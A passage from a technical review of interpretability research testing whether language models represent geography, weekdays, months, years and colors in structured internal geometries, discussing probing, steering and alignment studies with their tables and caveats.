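$$e_t = (1-c)^t e_0 \ \text{ toward the truth}, \qquad e_t = (1+c)^t e_0 \ \text{ away from it}.$$

Suppose $c = 0.05$ and the probe starts 500 kilometers off. Taking 80 steps toward the truth reduces the error to 8 kilometers, while taking 80 steps away increases it to nearly 25,000 kilometers, more than the distance between any two places on Earth. The real step size and probe may have behaved differently, but a push that far would probably break the model's answers whether or not the model used the map. Testing a random push of equal length would have settled this, but the researchers used random noise only in the classifier experiment.

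Accuracy may be the wrong measure. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a language model's success should be judged by the probability of an answer rather than by the true geography. The Tokyo experiment fits this standard better because it comes with a prediction about which countries should become more likely and which less likely. Running it on GPT-Neo's own completions would have been a stronger test. Even then, a change from Japan to Argentina could come from separate features for each country.

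### "Near" and "a hundred miles"

*Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) studies how Gemma 2 2B processes the word "near", which describes where one place is relative to another. The results are preliminary and come from a short conference abstract.

They took 249 British places with more than 50,000 inhabitants and wrote two kinds of prompt for each. One placed it "near the city of", and the other placed it at a stated distance from "the city of", with 20 distances from five to a thousand miles. The model had to continue with a city. The researchers then copied activations from the "near" prompt into the run with the stated distance, five layers at a time, and measured

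$$\text{effect} = D(\text{distance}, \text{near}) - D(\text{patched}, \text{near}),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. A positive effect means that the copied activations made the model's predictions more like those for "near".

The effect was strongest in the first layers, at the end of the number, such as at "hundred" in "two hundred miles". It was weaker and more spread out at "miles from". Longer distances generally gave larger effects, except for "a hundred miles" and "a thousand miles", perhaps because the model represents such round numbers less literally.

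The model's predictions therefore depend on the stated distance. But De Sabbata and colleagues didn't check whether the predicted cities were at that distance, so the model could be responding to the wording without using actual distances between places. The prompts also don't align token for token, because "near" is one token and every distance takes at least two.

### Filling gaps in Los Angeles and London

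A map should also help with places that a model has no information about, because it shows what is around them. Chu and colleagues tested this with their Airbnb listings for Los Angeles and London, which provided more than 220,000 descriptions per city. They divided each city into a grid and withheld a random 20% of the cells. They then trained three models on the rest and asked them to describe locations in both the observed and the withheld cells.

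They compared several ways of giving the model a location. One was to write the coordinates as text. Text is an awkward format for this, since 33.999 and 34.001 are close together but share few digits. Another was a continuous input, a list of 144 numbers that changes gradually with position and that a small added network converts into the form of a token. The table gives the similarity in meaning between the models' descriptions and the hosts' own (higher is better):

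| City | Model | Observed, text | Observed, continuous | Withheld, text | Withheld, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | gpt-oss-20b | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.533 | 0.552 |
| Los Angeles | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.562 | 0.554 | 0.535 | 0.543 |
| Los Angeles | Gemma-4-12B | 0.557 | 0.552 | 0.542 | 0.545 |
| London | gpt-oss-20b | 0.566 | 0.573 | 0.552 | 0.561 |
| London | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.585 | 0.577 | 0.558 | 0.561 |
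| London | Gemma-4-12B | 0.583 | 0.568 | 0.560 | 0.562 |

Text input was better in five of the six observed cases, probably because exact coordinates work well as a label for a memorized description. The continuous input was better in all six withheld cases. On a second measure, which compares wording, it was better in five of those six, and text was better for Qwen in Los Angeles.

Copying the descriptions of the four nearest training locations scored 0.521 in Los Angeles and 0.531 in London. Models given either text or continuous input scored higher, so they had learned more than to repeat the neighbors. In London, text input gave most of the improvement, beating copying by 0.022 to 0.029, and continuous input added at most 0.008. A model given only the number of a grid cell did worse than copying, as expected, since the numbers of withheld cells never appeared in its training.

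The gaps were small, since a cell was about half a kilometer across in Los Angeles and a little over one kilometer in London, and most withheld cells had observed neighbors. The models were also trained on these cities, and the continuous input supplied much of the spatial structure. The study shows that a language model can learn to interpolate within a city, but it provides little evidence about whether the map that probes find in an ordinary model supports such inferences.

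### Coordinates in the question, or only names

*GPSBench* tests what models can do without extra training. It has 57,800 questions in 17 tasks, nine of which need only calculation with coordinates, while the other eight need knowledge of the world. The researchers tested 14 models with little or no reasoning before the answer. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Distance, from coordinates | Bearing, from coordinates | Compass direction, from coordinates | Compass direction, from names |
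|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 70.7 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9 | 99.2 | 69.7 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.1 | 97.5 | 47.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.2 | 45.1 | 32.4 | 35.1 |
| Average of 14 models | 90.6 | 77.6 | 53.6 | 51.8 |

With coordinates, the best models calculated distances and bearings almost perfectly. With only the names of two cities, they chose the right direction from north, south, east and west about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This gap does not establish that the models lack a usable map, because even with coordinates GPT-5.1 chose the right compass direction only 70.7% of the time (third column), although it could calculate the bearing. Some of the errors probably come from the format, since a city to the northwest is both north and west. The two direction tasks also use different pairs of cities, usually on different continents in one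 and always on the same continent in the other.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the same questions with and without coordinates, using an existing set of 22 designed to expose biases. One asks whether Toronto is northeast or northwest of Portland, Oregon. Toronto is farther south, at 43.7° north compared with Portland's 45.5°, but models tended to put it to the north because Canada is north of the United States. On ten questions of this kind, GPT-4.1 got seven right from the names alone and all ten with coordinates.

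This is the mistake one would expect from a model that places each city at the center of its country, and it fits the finding that probes on Llama-2 order places only weakly within countries. The sample is tiny, however, and coordinates didn't always help. GPT-4.1 got all eight questions about two other biases wrong, with or without coordinates.

### Knowing a latitude and using a map

A model can work out that Portland is north of Toronto in two ways. It can recall the two latitudes as facts and compare the numbers, or it can compare the cities' positions in an internal map. A correct answer doesn't show which method the model used. Recalled facts can even be more precise than the map. For example, some models state star positions far more precisely than Berdnikov and Liokumovich could read them from the activations.

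Models often lack the facts for ordinary towns too. GPSBench gave models a town's name and one of its coordinates and asked for the other. On average, their answers were within 0.1° only 8.3% of the time, and the best model's were 12.4% of the time.

A model may also fail to use the geographic facts that probes find in it. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) asked models with up to 8 billion parameters about the direction and distance between British electoral wards. Probes found these concepts in most of the models' activations, but the models often contradicted themselves on paired questions, such as whether Prescot is west of Todmorden and whether it is east of it. Adding geometric measurements to the questions didn't improve the answers, even when the researchers also defined the distance at which "close" becomes "far". Coordinates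 did help GPT-4.1, a larger model, so the failure may be partly a weakness of small models.

Training on calculations doesn't necessarily improve a model's geography. GPSBench reports that training Qwen3-30B on its tasks raised the model's score for finding a point partway between two coordinates from 6.4% to 25.3%, but lowered its score for directions between named cities from 42.5% to 22.9%. The model's score for calculating bearings also fell, so the training may have harmed its performance more generally.

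Researchers could test whether a model uses a map or only stores separate facts by combining the Portland question with a push along latitude. They could ask an open model for Portland's latitude and, separately, whether Portland is north of Toronto, then push Portland's activation south and ask both again. If only the stated latitude changed, the latitude direction would be storing a fact that the model doesn't use for comparisons. If the answer about Toronto also changed once the push exceeded about 2°, and random pushes of the same length had no such effect, the model would be using Portland's position to compare the two cities.

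## Do models compute with calendar circles and timelines?

The calendar is a stricter reference than a map because it has rules for calculation. Two days after Saturday is always Monday. Years are ordered and evenly spaced, so 1625 and 1626 are as far apart as 2025 and 2026. Researchers can therefore test whether a model arranges days, months and years correctly and whether it calculates with that arrangement.

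### Adding days by rotation

If the days are numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, two days after Saturday is 5 + 2 = 7. That is past the last number, so the count starts again at 0, which is Monday. This is addition modulo 7, which means adding the numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 7. Months work the same way with 12.

A circle can do both steps at once. Put day $k$ at the angle $2\pi k/7$, so that neighboring days are about 51° apart. Rotating Saturday by two steps, or 103°, lands on Monday, with no extra step for the end of the week. If the starting day has the angle $a$ and the number of days to add has the angle $b$, the answer has the coordinates

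$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b, \qquad \sin(a+b) = \sin a\cos b + \cos a\sin b.$$

A network that adds by rotating points around a circle has to multiply the coordinates of two points and combine the products. Small networks trained only on modular addition can learn this method, which researchers call the Clock algorithm. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that general language models use a version of it for ordinary sums. In its account, the middle layers combine the helices that represent two numbers into a helix for their sum, and later layers convert that helix into the answer.

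### Circles that don't split into lines

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent weekdays and months as circles. They used sparse autoencoders, which express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They then grouped similar directions and looked at the shape each group produced.

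Any two unrelated features can be drawn on the same plot, so the researchers needed a definition of a truly two-dimensional feature. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might split in the first way, and a set of yes-or-no features for dog breeds splits in the second. A circle doesn't split in either way, because $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ means that knowing $x$ leaves at most two possible values for $y$, and no direction in the plane stays near zero for most of the days. Real activations never fit the definition perfectly, so the researchers measured how irreducible each group of features was. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the ones for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

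They then gave models questions such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 combinations for weekdays and 144 for months:

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right. GPT-2 therefore has the circles but can't do the sums, so a circle in a model is not evidence that the model can do modular arithmetic. The two larger models failed when the researchers wrote the same problems as plain modular addition, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

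To test whether the larger models use the circle, Engels and colleagues replaced the starting day's position on it with another day's position. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, so that no other encoding of the day there could affect the answer. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried points at many angles and distances from the circle's center, and the answer depended on the angle.

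These interventions show that later layers get the starting day from the circle, but not that they rotate it to compute the answer. Seven points on a circle are also seven distinct labels, and a model could convert each label into a number and add the numbers. An experiment by Tiblias and colleagues has the same limitation. They added noise to the parts of the activations that contained dates and times, and the models' answers got worse, while equal noise elsewhere had almost no effect. But noise in those parts would have erased the dates however the models used them.

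### Six months after August is 14

Rotation and ordinary addition both give February for "six months after August", so a correct answer doesn't show which one a model used. The intermediate step can distinguish them, because a rotation by six months goes straight to February, while ordinary addition goes through 6 + 8 = 14.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for that step in Llama-3.1-8B. For additions of up to one full cycle, the model answered 82% of month questions correctly, 92% of weekday questions, and 97% of questions about hours on a 24-hour clock. Most errors came from questions that pass the end of the cycle, such as "two months after December". These questions are no harder to answer by rotation, but a model that adds first has to convert the sum back to a position in the cycle.

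The researchers trained small subspaces of the activations that they could swap between prompts. For example, they moved the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" and checked whether the answer became December. At the last word of the prompt, swapping either the month or the number to add worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. After that MLP, swapping the month worked far less often, but swapping the answer worked almost every time, so layer 18 must be where the model combines the two inputs. The same pattern appeared for ordinary sums such as "6+8=".

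They next swapped the result of layer 18 between the two kinds of question. Moving it from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Moving it from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model answer "14". Swaps from month questions into sums never produced the name of a month, and they gave the expected number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100 as correct. Sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers although both correspond to September, a difference that a rotation around the year would have discarded.

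Llama often answered questions such as "twenty months after October" incorrectly, but in 63% of the swaps from failed questions, the number that came out was the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month, here June.

The addition itself does use circles, but they are decimal. Feucht and colleagues found that layer 18 represents a sum $n$ by its position on several circles, with the angle

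$$\theta_T = \frac{2\pi n}{T}, \qquad T \in \{2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100\}.$$

The circle with $T = 2$ separates odd numbers from even ones. The circle with $T = 10$ gives the last digit, so 4 and 14 are in the same place on it, but the circle with $T = 20$ separates them. In this layer, 28 neurons perform most of this computation. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons left it at 86%.

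In this model, the calendar circle is present at the word "August", where it identifies the month. At the last word of the prompt, probes found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the addition. This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed the starting day before the model did the addition.

The evidence for the intermediate 14 is strong, but it comes from one model and only from questions that count forward. Feucht and colleagues didn't test questions like "four months before July", and they didn't work out how the model turns 14 into February. When they tried to set the sum through the decimal circles alone, they had to enlarge the circles tenfold, so other parts of the activation probably carry some of the sum.

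### What lies between Monday and Tuesday?

A circle drawn through seven points, one for each day of the week, has arcs between them that may not mean anything. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested these arcs in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) by moving Llama-3.1-8B's activations from one day to another in 50 small steps. They gave the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

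When they followed the curve, the model's probabilities passed smoothly from each day to the next. When they followed a straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbors, because the line cuts through the middle of the circle. To compare the two routes, they measured how far the output probabilities $p$ were from the nearest set $q$ on a curve fitted to the model's normal outputs:

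$$d(p,q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}.$$

The distance is zero when the two sets are identical. For weekdays, the total distance along the route averaged 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the straight line. For months, the averages were 0.36 and 1.09. The researchers also searched for activations that would produce the smooth change in outputs, and the route they found was closer to the curve than to the straight line. They concluded that the geometry of the activations shapes behavior.

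Gupta and colleagues reached a different conclusion in October 2026. They also moved activations around a curve through the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B, but at layer 2, at the weekday in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. They measured how strongly later activations respond to a tiny change at layer 2 and found seven regions of low sensitivity, one around each day. These regions extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. Part of the pattern came from the scores for the weekday names, but a weaker version remained when they removed those names from the output.

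Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the arcs could represent the time of day, since 11 p.m. on Monday is close to 1 a.m. on Tuesday. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly toward Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same small shifts, but phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When they used exact clock times, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane.

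The clearest result came from an intervention on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation halfway toward its neighbor along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance along a direction that separates early from late, outside the ring's plane, changed the prediction by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 hours the other. Llama represents the time of day separately from the weekday, much as a written timestamp does.

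Uncertainty between two days doesn't put activations on the arc between them either. With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed near one of the two spokes and moved toward the center as the two days became equally likely. In ordinary web text, the days formed seven separate clusters once the researchers subtracted a shift that the surrounding text applied equally to all seven. That shift caused most of the apparent blurring between days.

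Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so little processing remains at layer 28, and a mixture of two days turns fairly directly into a mixture of probabilities. At layer 2, the remaining layers can pull an in-between activation toward the nearest day. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this by rerunning Wurgaft and colleagues' arithmetic questions with the change made at layer 2, where they also found the staircase.

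The two studies' prompts also differ in whether the model is about to name a weekday. The seven weekday names together have 74% of the next-token probability in the arithmetic questions, but only 2% in the sentences about everyday events. Wurgaft and colleagues grouped activations by the answer, so their curve describes a day the model is about to give. Gupta and colleagues grouped them by the day in the sentence, so their curve describes a day the model has just read.

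Both sets of measurements can be right, but the smooth curve at layer 28 is weak evidence that the model has a continuous concept of the week. The staircase is consistent with the calendar, which has no day between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays may be unusually discrete for this reason, so their result may not extend to continuous quantities.

### Editing a birth year

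Years are a better test of a continuous scale. Probes can predict years of death and release dates fairly accurately, but if the model has a timeline, researchers should also be able to move a person along it. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama-2-13B when well-known people were born and looked for directions in the activations that predicted its answers. Seven directions explained 91% of the variance. The target was the year the model stated, correct or not, so this score measures agreement with the model's answers rather than the historical record.

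They then pushed the activations along single directions. Llama gives the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year correctly as 1902. Under pushes of increasing strength along one direction, it answered as follows:

| Push | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated birth year | 1880 | 1882 | 1882 | 1902 | 1929 | 1957 | 1968 | 2012 | 2012 |

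The answers stay in the right order, but pushes of the same size don't change them by the same number of years. An early push adds 27 years, a later one of the same size adds 11, and the last adds none. In the other direction, the answer immediately drops by 20 years and then barely changes. Heinzerling and Inui therefore claim only a monotonic representation, one that preserves order. This example is also one of their best. Along the direction most closely related to birth year, the answers went from 1902 back to 1619 and then forward to 1888. Averaged over 100 other people, the rank correlation between the push and the stated year was 0.84.

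Pushing along a birth-year direction also changed the stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is expected, because people born later usually die later. But pushes meant for one property often changed unrelated ones too. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it was 0.65 and 0.53. The directions may partly represent how large a number is, whatever it measures.

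A follow-up, *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024), tested whether models use such directions to compare people's birth and death years. The researchers asked Llama-3-8B questions such as whether Cristiano Ronaldo was born before Lionel Messi, then shifted the second person's activation along a birth-year direction. In the first half of the network, this reversed the answer more often than random shifts did. The same happened with death years, and with birth years in two other models.

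El-Shangiti and colleagues also tried it with latitude, the closest existing experiment to pushing Portland south and asking whether it is still north of Toronto. The advantage over random pushes was much smaller there. But the model compared latitudes correctly at most 56% of the time, compared with about 75% for birth and death years, so there was little ability for the push to disrupt. They also counted every reversed answer, whether or not the push should have reversed it. The evidence would be stronger if the answer changed just as the second person's year passed the first's.

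### Years that shrink with distance

The uneven steps in Popper's birth year might be accidents of a few common numbers. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, report a more regular distortion. In July 2025, they asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, a million ratings per model. They compared the ratings with a distance that shrinks as years get further from a reference year $R$. For two years $i$ and $j$ on the same side of $R$, it is

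$$d_{\text{ref}}(i,j) = \bigl|\log|R-i| - \log|R-j|\bigr|.$$

With $R = 2025$, the years 2015 and 2005 are 10 and 20 years away, so the distance between them is $\log 2$. The years 1825 and 1625 are 200 and 400 years away, so they are also $\log 2$ apart, even though two centuries separate them instead of a decade. This resembles the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, which says that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.

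In most of the models, this distance predicted the ratings better than the difference between the logarithms of the years or the number of digits that differ, and it fitted larger models better. Probes showed a similar change inside the models, from representing years more like plain numbers in earlier layers to arranging them around the reference year in later ones. The researchers also identified neurons that respond more to a number when it is labeled as a year. In some larger models, these neurons' average activity was lowest near the present and rose toward the past and the future.

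Li, Yao and colleagues fixed the reference year at 2025 in advance rather than estimating it from the models, because they thought that fitting it would mix up too many influences. When they did estimate it, by finding where neighboring years seemed least alike, they got 2010 for the largest Llama, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2020 for the largest Qwen, and 2024 for GPT-4o. There is good evidence for a reference point in the recent past, but not for 2025 specifically.

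Models also seem to represent durations on a logarithmic scale. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) gave seven models scenarios with ten time scales, from one day to 500 years. The logarithm of the duration explained 91% to 95% of the variance along a direction that separates short from long. With only ten averages, a model that merely put the durations in order could also score highly, so $R^2$ alone can't establish that the scale is logarithmic. For durations, steering along a straight line was usually as natural as steering along a fitted curve, which was better in only 3 of 14 combinations of model and prompt type. That makes sense if the durations lie close to a line, because a straight path would then not cut across a circle.

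### Is a compressed timeline wrong?

A compressed timeline is wrong as a measure of elapsed time, since every century is the same length. But the models rated how similar years are, which can't be read off a calendar. Much of what people write about 1625 would fit 1626 equally well, whereas 2019 and 2020 were very different years. Separating recent years more should therefore help a model predict text.

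Some evidence suggests that the compression comes from the text. Li, Yao and colleagues found that years in the distant past and the future also cluster together in three embedding models. Future years were especially similar, probably because few texts describe distinct events in them. Embedding models are themselves neural networks, so this result doesn't measure the text directly. The researchers prefer to describe the timeline as the model's subjective construction of the world, but patterns in the text may explain most of it.

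Compression also doesn't prevent exact answers, because a later layer could in principle undo the logarithm. The cost is precision. If a model stores $u = \log(R-y)$ for a past year $y$ with a small error $\varepsilon$, the error in years is about

$$(R-y)\,\varepsilon.$$

With $R = 2025$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the error is six months for 2015 and 20 years for 1625. If mistakes about dates grew this way, compression would count as an error about the calendar, but similarity ratings can't show whether they do.

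The evidence from names also suggests that models don't use one compressed timeline for everything. For songs, films and books, the function of time that Modell found most readable was almost exactly the release year. A logarithmic scale centered on 2025 would have been easy to notice, because it makes the 2010s nearly eight times as long as the 1950s. The compression may therefore be specific to years written as numbers, or to requests to judge similarity.

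## What is the correct reference for color?

The reference for color is an average of many people's judgments of how similar colors are, and it has errors of its own. For color, researchers want to check similarity, which depends on human vision. An instrument can measure the light a tomato reflects, just as a calendar fixes the number of years between two dates, but neither measures similarity. People have to judge whether the tomato's red is closer to orange or to pink, and their judgments differ.

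### From Munsell's chips to CIELAB

Around 1900 the American art teacher Albert Munsell began arranging color samples so that neighboring samples looked equally different. He described each one by its hue, its value (how light it is) and its chroma (how strong the color is). The arrangement is lopsided because a light yellow can be much stronger than a light purple. The painted samples, called chips, are still a standard set of colors for experiments.

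CIELAB, which the International Commission on Illumination defined in 1976, replaces the chips with coordinates: $L^*$ for lightness (0 to 100), $a^*$ for green to red, and $b^*$ for blue to yellow. The original formula for the difference between two colors is ordinary straight-line distance:

$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2 + (\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2}.$$

If distance matched perceived difference perfectly, colors that people can only just tell apart would be the same distance apart everywhere. Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* with eight people, who each picked the odd one out of three colored blobs about 12,000 times. People noticed the smallest differences near gray and needed larger ones for stronger colors. The researchers drew contours around each reference color to mark where people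 could just notice a difference. The contours predicted by the 1976 formula looked very little like the measured ones. Two later formulas, including the current standard, CIEDE2000, came much closer.

Even the newer formulas are meant for small differences. In *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*, Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2026) write that color still has no generally accepted measure of perceived distance, and that CIEDE2000 doesn't supply a consistent one for the whole space. A comparison with a language model uses every pair of colors, and most pairs are as far apart as red and green. Hong and colleagues note that people's judgments at that range often break the rules of straight-line distance.

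Averaging over people seems to be the smaller problem. Koenderink and colleagues asked eight observers to adjust a color until it looked clearly different from each of 35 reference colors. The change they needed varied by a factor of about four between observers, but they largely agreed on which reference colors needed a bigger change, with a median correlation of 0.82 between observers.

### Four ways to compare two arrangements

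The simplest comparison uses a linear probe, the same kind researchers use for latitude, to predict $L^*$, $a^*$ and $b^*$ from the activation. The probe can ignore any part of the activation unrelated to color.

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares activations with CIELAB without fitting any parameters. Researchers make one table of the differences between every pair of colors in CIELAB and another of the differences between their activations, then correlate the two tables. The tables are the same size even though the activations may have thousands of entries and CIELAB has only three. Kriegeskorte and Kievit explain in *Representational geometry* (2013) that comparing such tables avoids having to work out which part of one system corresponds to which part of the other.

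Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares two tables, but first turns distances into similarities. One common version uses

$$K_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the distance between colors $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma$ is the median distance. Identical colors get 1, a pair at the median distance gets 0.61, and a pair twice as far apart gets 0.14, so differences among very distant pairs hardly count. After centering both tables and scaling them to the same overall size, researchers multiply matching entries and add up the products. A score of 1 means that the tables are the same, and a score near 0 means that they have almost nothing in common.

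All three methods assume that red in one table corresponds to red in the other. Unsupervised alignment removes the labels and tries to recover them from the distances alone, like someone matching two maps with the city names erased. Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport looks for the matching $\Gamma$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D_{ij} - D'_{kl}\right)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl},$$

where $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the weight for matching color $i$ in one table with color $k$ in the other. The penalty is large when two colors that are close in one table end up matched with two that are far apart in the other. The score is the share of colors that end up matched with themselves.

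This test is much harder, and symmetry can make it fail. Twelve hues evenly spaced around a circle fit an identical circle equally well in 24 ways, because there are 12 rotations, each with or without a flip. Only one of these fits matches every label correctly. Real colors are less regular, but a low matching rate can still mean that several matchings fit almost equally well.

### Eighteen color words

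Abdou and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models of the same generation. They kept the 18 words that people used most often to name the chips, from "red" to "aqua". They gave the models each word alone, in random sentences from the web, and in 366 template sentences such as "the skirt is red" and "i have a red skirt". For comparison, they used a co-occurrence table and fastText's static embeddings.

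| Source of the vectors | Similarity analysis (Kendall's τ) | Linear mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence within three words | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT, template sentences, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, template sentences, best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The linear mapping scores are shares of variance explained, minus the share explained after shuffling the chips' coordinates. They look impressive, but most of the score probably comes from the people who named the chips. Abdou and colleagues represented each chip $c$ by averaging the vectors $e_w$ of the words people had used for it, weighted by how many people used each one. Suppose a linear map $W$ sends every word's vector to that word's average position in CIELAB, $y_w$. Then

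$$x_c = \sum_w p(w\mid c)\,e_w \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W x_c = \sum_w p(w\mid c)\,y_w.$$

The prediction for a chip that half the speakers call "blue" and half call "green" falls halfway between blue and green, which is about right. But a map that gives predictions like this exists for almost any set of vectors, including random ones, because there are only 18 words and each vector has far more than 18 entries. The shuffled control does not detect this problem, just as it does not detect the clues in place names. This would also explain why methods as different as word counts and ELECTRA scored within a few points of each other.

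The similarity analysis doesn't have this problem. A τ of 0.24 means that BERT and CIELAB give the same answer about which of two pairs of colors is more alike about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agreement is real but modest, and fastText's is almost the same. BERT's figure comes from its best layer, and its average over all layers was 0.19. Abdou and colleagues conclude that language models represent the structure of color markedly better than simple statistics do. Their results support this when the baseline is raw co-occurrence counts, but barely when it is fastText.

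Agreement with CIELAB rose with model size, from 0.08 for the smallest version of BERT to 0.24 for the largest. Two models trained on images or video as well as text did no better than the text-only ones. Representations of warm colors, such as red and yellow, matched CIELAB better than those of blues and greens. This may be because objects people care about tend to be warm-colored while backgrounds tend to be cool, so people talk about warm colors more precisely.

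Color words that often occur in fixed phrases, like "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched less well, while those that describe many different nouns matched better. Sentences that state an object's color, such as "the banana is yellow", gave no detectable advantage. Predictions were also slightly worse for color chips that people named inconsistently.

### GPT-4 agrees with people more closely than CIELAB does

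Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, compared models with people's own judgments instead. They used ratings from 426 people with typical color vision, who scored pairs of 93 colors from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the colors as hex codes, the six-character codes used on web pages, and asked for ratings on the same scale. The study measures the models' answers, not their activations, which OpenAI did not make available. Patel and Pavlick tested a related skill by giving models a few color words with their codes.

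| Compared with people's ratings | Correlation | Colors matched without labels (of 93) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 (91.4%) |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4 (4.3%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 (11.8%) |
| RGB screen values | 0.60 | 5 (5.4%) |

CIELAB correlates with human color judgments almost as well as GPT-4 does, and clearly better than GPT-3.5 does. But it does worse than GPT-3.5 when colors have to be matched without their labels, a task where random matching would get one color right on average. When GPT-3.5 mismatches a color, it tends to confuse it with a similar one, while CIELAB's matches show no such pattern. A correlation can be high just because both sets of color distances put reds far from greens, even if they disagree about the order of the reds.

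Kawakita and colleagues measured CIELAB distance with CIEDE2000, so an outdated formula doesn't explain why CIELAB matched human ratings less well than GPT-4 did. The rating scale may explain it, at least in part. Human ratings stop at 7, so beyond some point a larger difference can't get a higher rating, whereas CIELAB distances keep growing. This leveling off doesn't affect a rank correlation, but it does affect optimal transport, which compares the actual values. The researchers only rescaled each table to run from 0 to 1, which doesn't correct for it. GPT-4 had the advantage of answering on the same scale as the people. In their similarity analysis, Abdou and colleagues had allowed for the leveling off by converting a CIELAB distance $d$ to a similarity of $\exp(-0.001\,d^2)$, which falls to 0.08 at a distance of 50. CIELAB might match people better with a correction like this.

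The matching rate is also a poor test of whether someone perceives color. A second group of 257 people with red-green color blindness matched the typical group on only 7 of the 93 colors, fewer than GPT-3.5 did. They see colors, but their judgments are arranged differently enough for the matching to fail.

GPT-4's success also doesn't show how it represents color. Its training may have included images as well as text, and the prompt began "People described pairs of colors using their hex codes", which encourages it to predict what people would say. When the researchers showed a version of GPT-4 the colors themselves, it matched slightly fewer of them than it had from the codes.

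A model that reproduced the average human ratings exactly would correlate with CIELAB at 0.71, so a model that scored higher would match CIELAB better but people less well. The exact number applies only to these 93 colors and this measure, but in other studies that use CIELAB as the reference, a model that matched human ratings exactly would clearly still score below 1.

### Color names in many languages

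The most detailed study of activations is *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026), which tested five text-only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and one model that also takes images. The first dataset has 8,521 plain descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green". The second has 21,364 names in six languages that users of a website invented, such as "garden's darkest night". The third has 122 Munsell chips.

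Alignment with CIELAB, measured by CKA, was between 0 and 0.2. For both sets of descriptions, it was highest in the first few layers and fell by about 80% by the last layer. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, alignment for the plain English descriptions peaked at layer 0, which holds the vectors the model looks up for each token before any processing. Later layers make place names much easier to locate, but they don't improve the color geometry in these three models.

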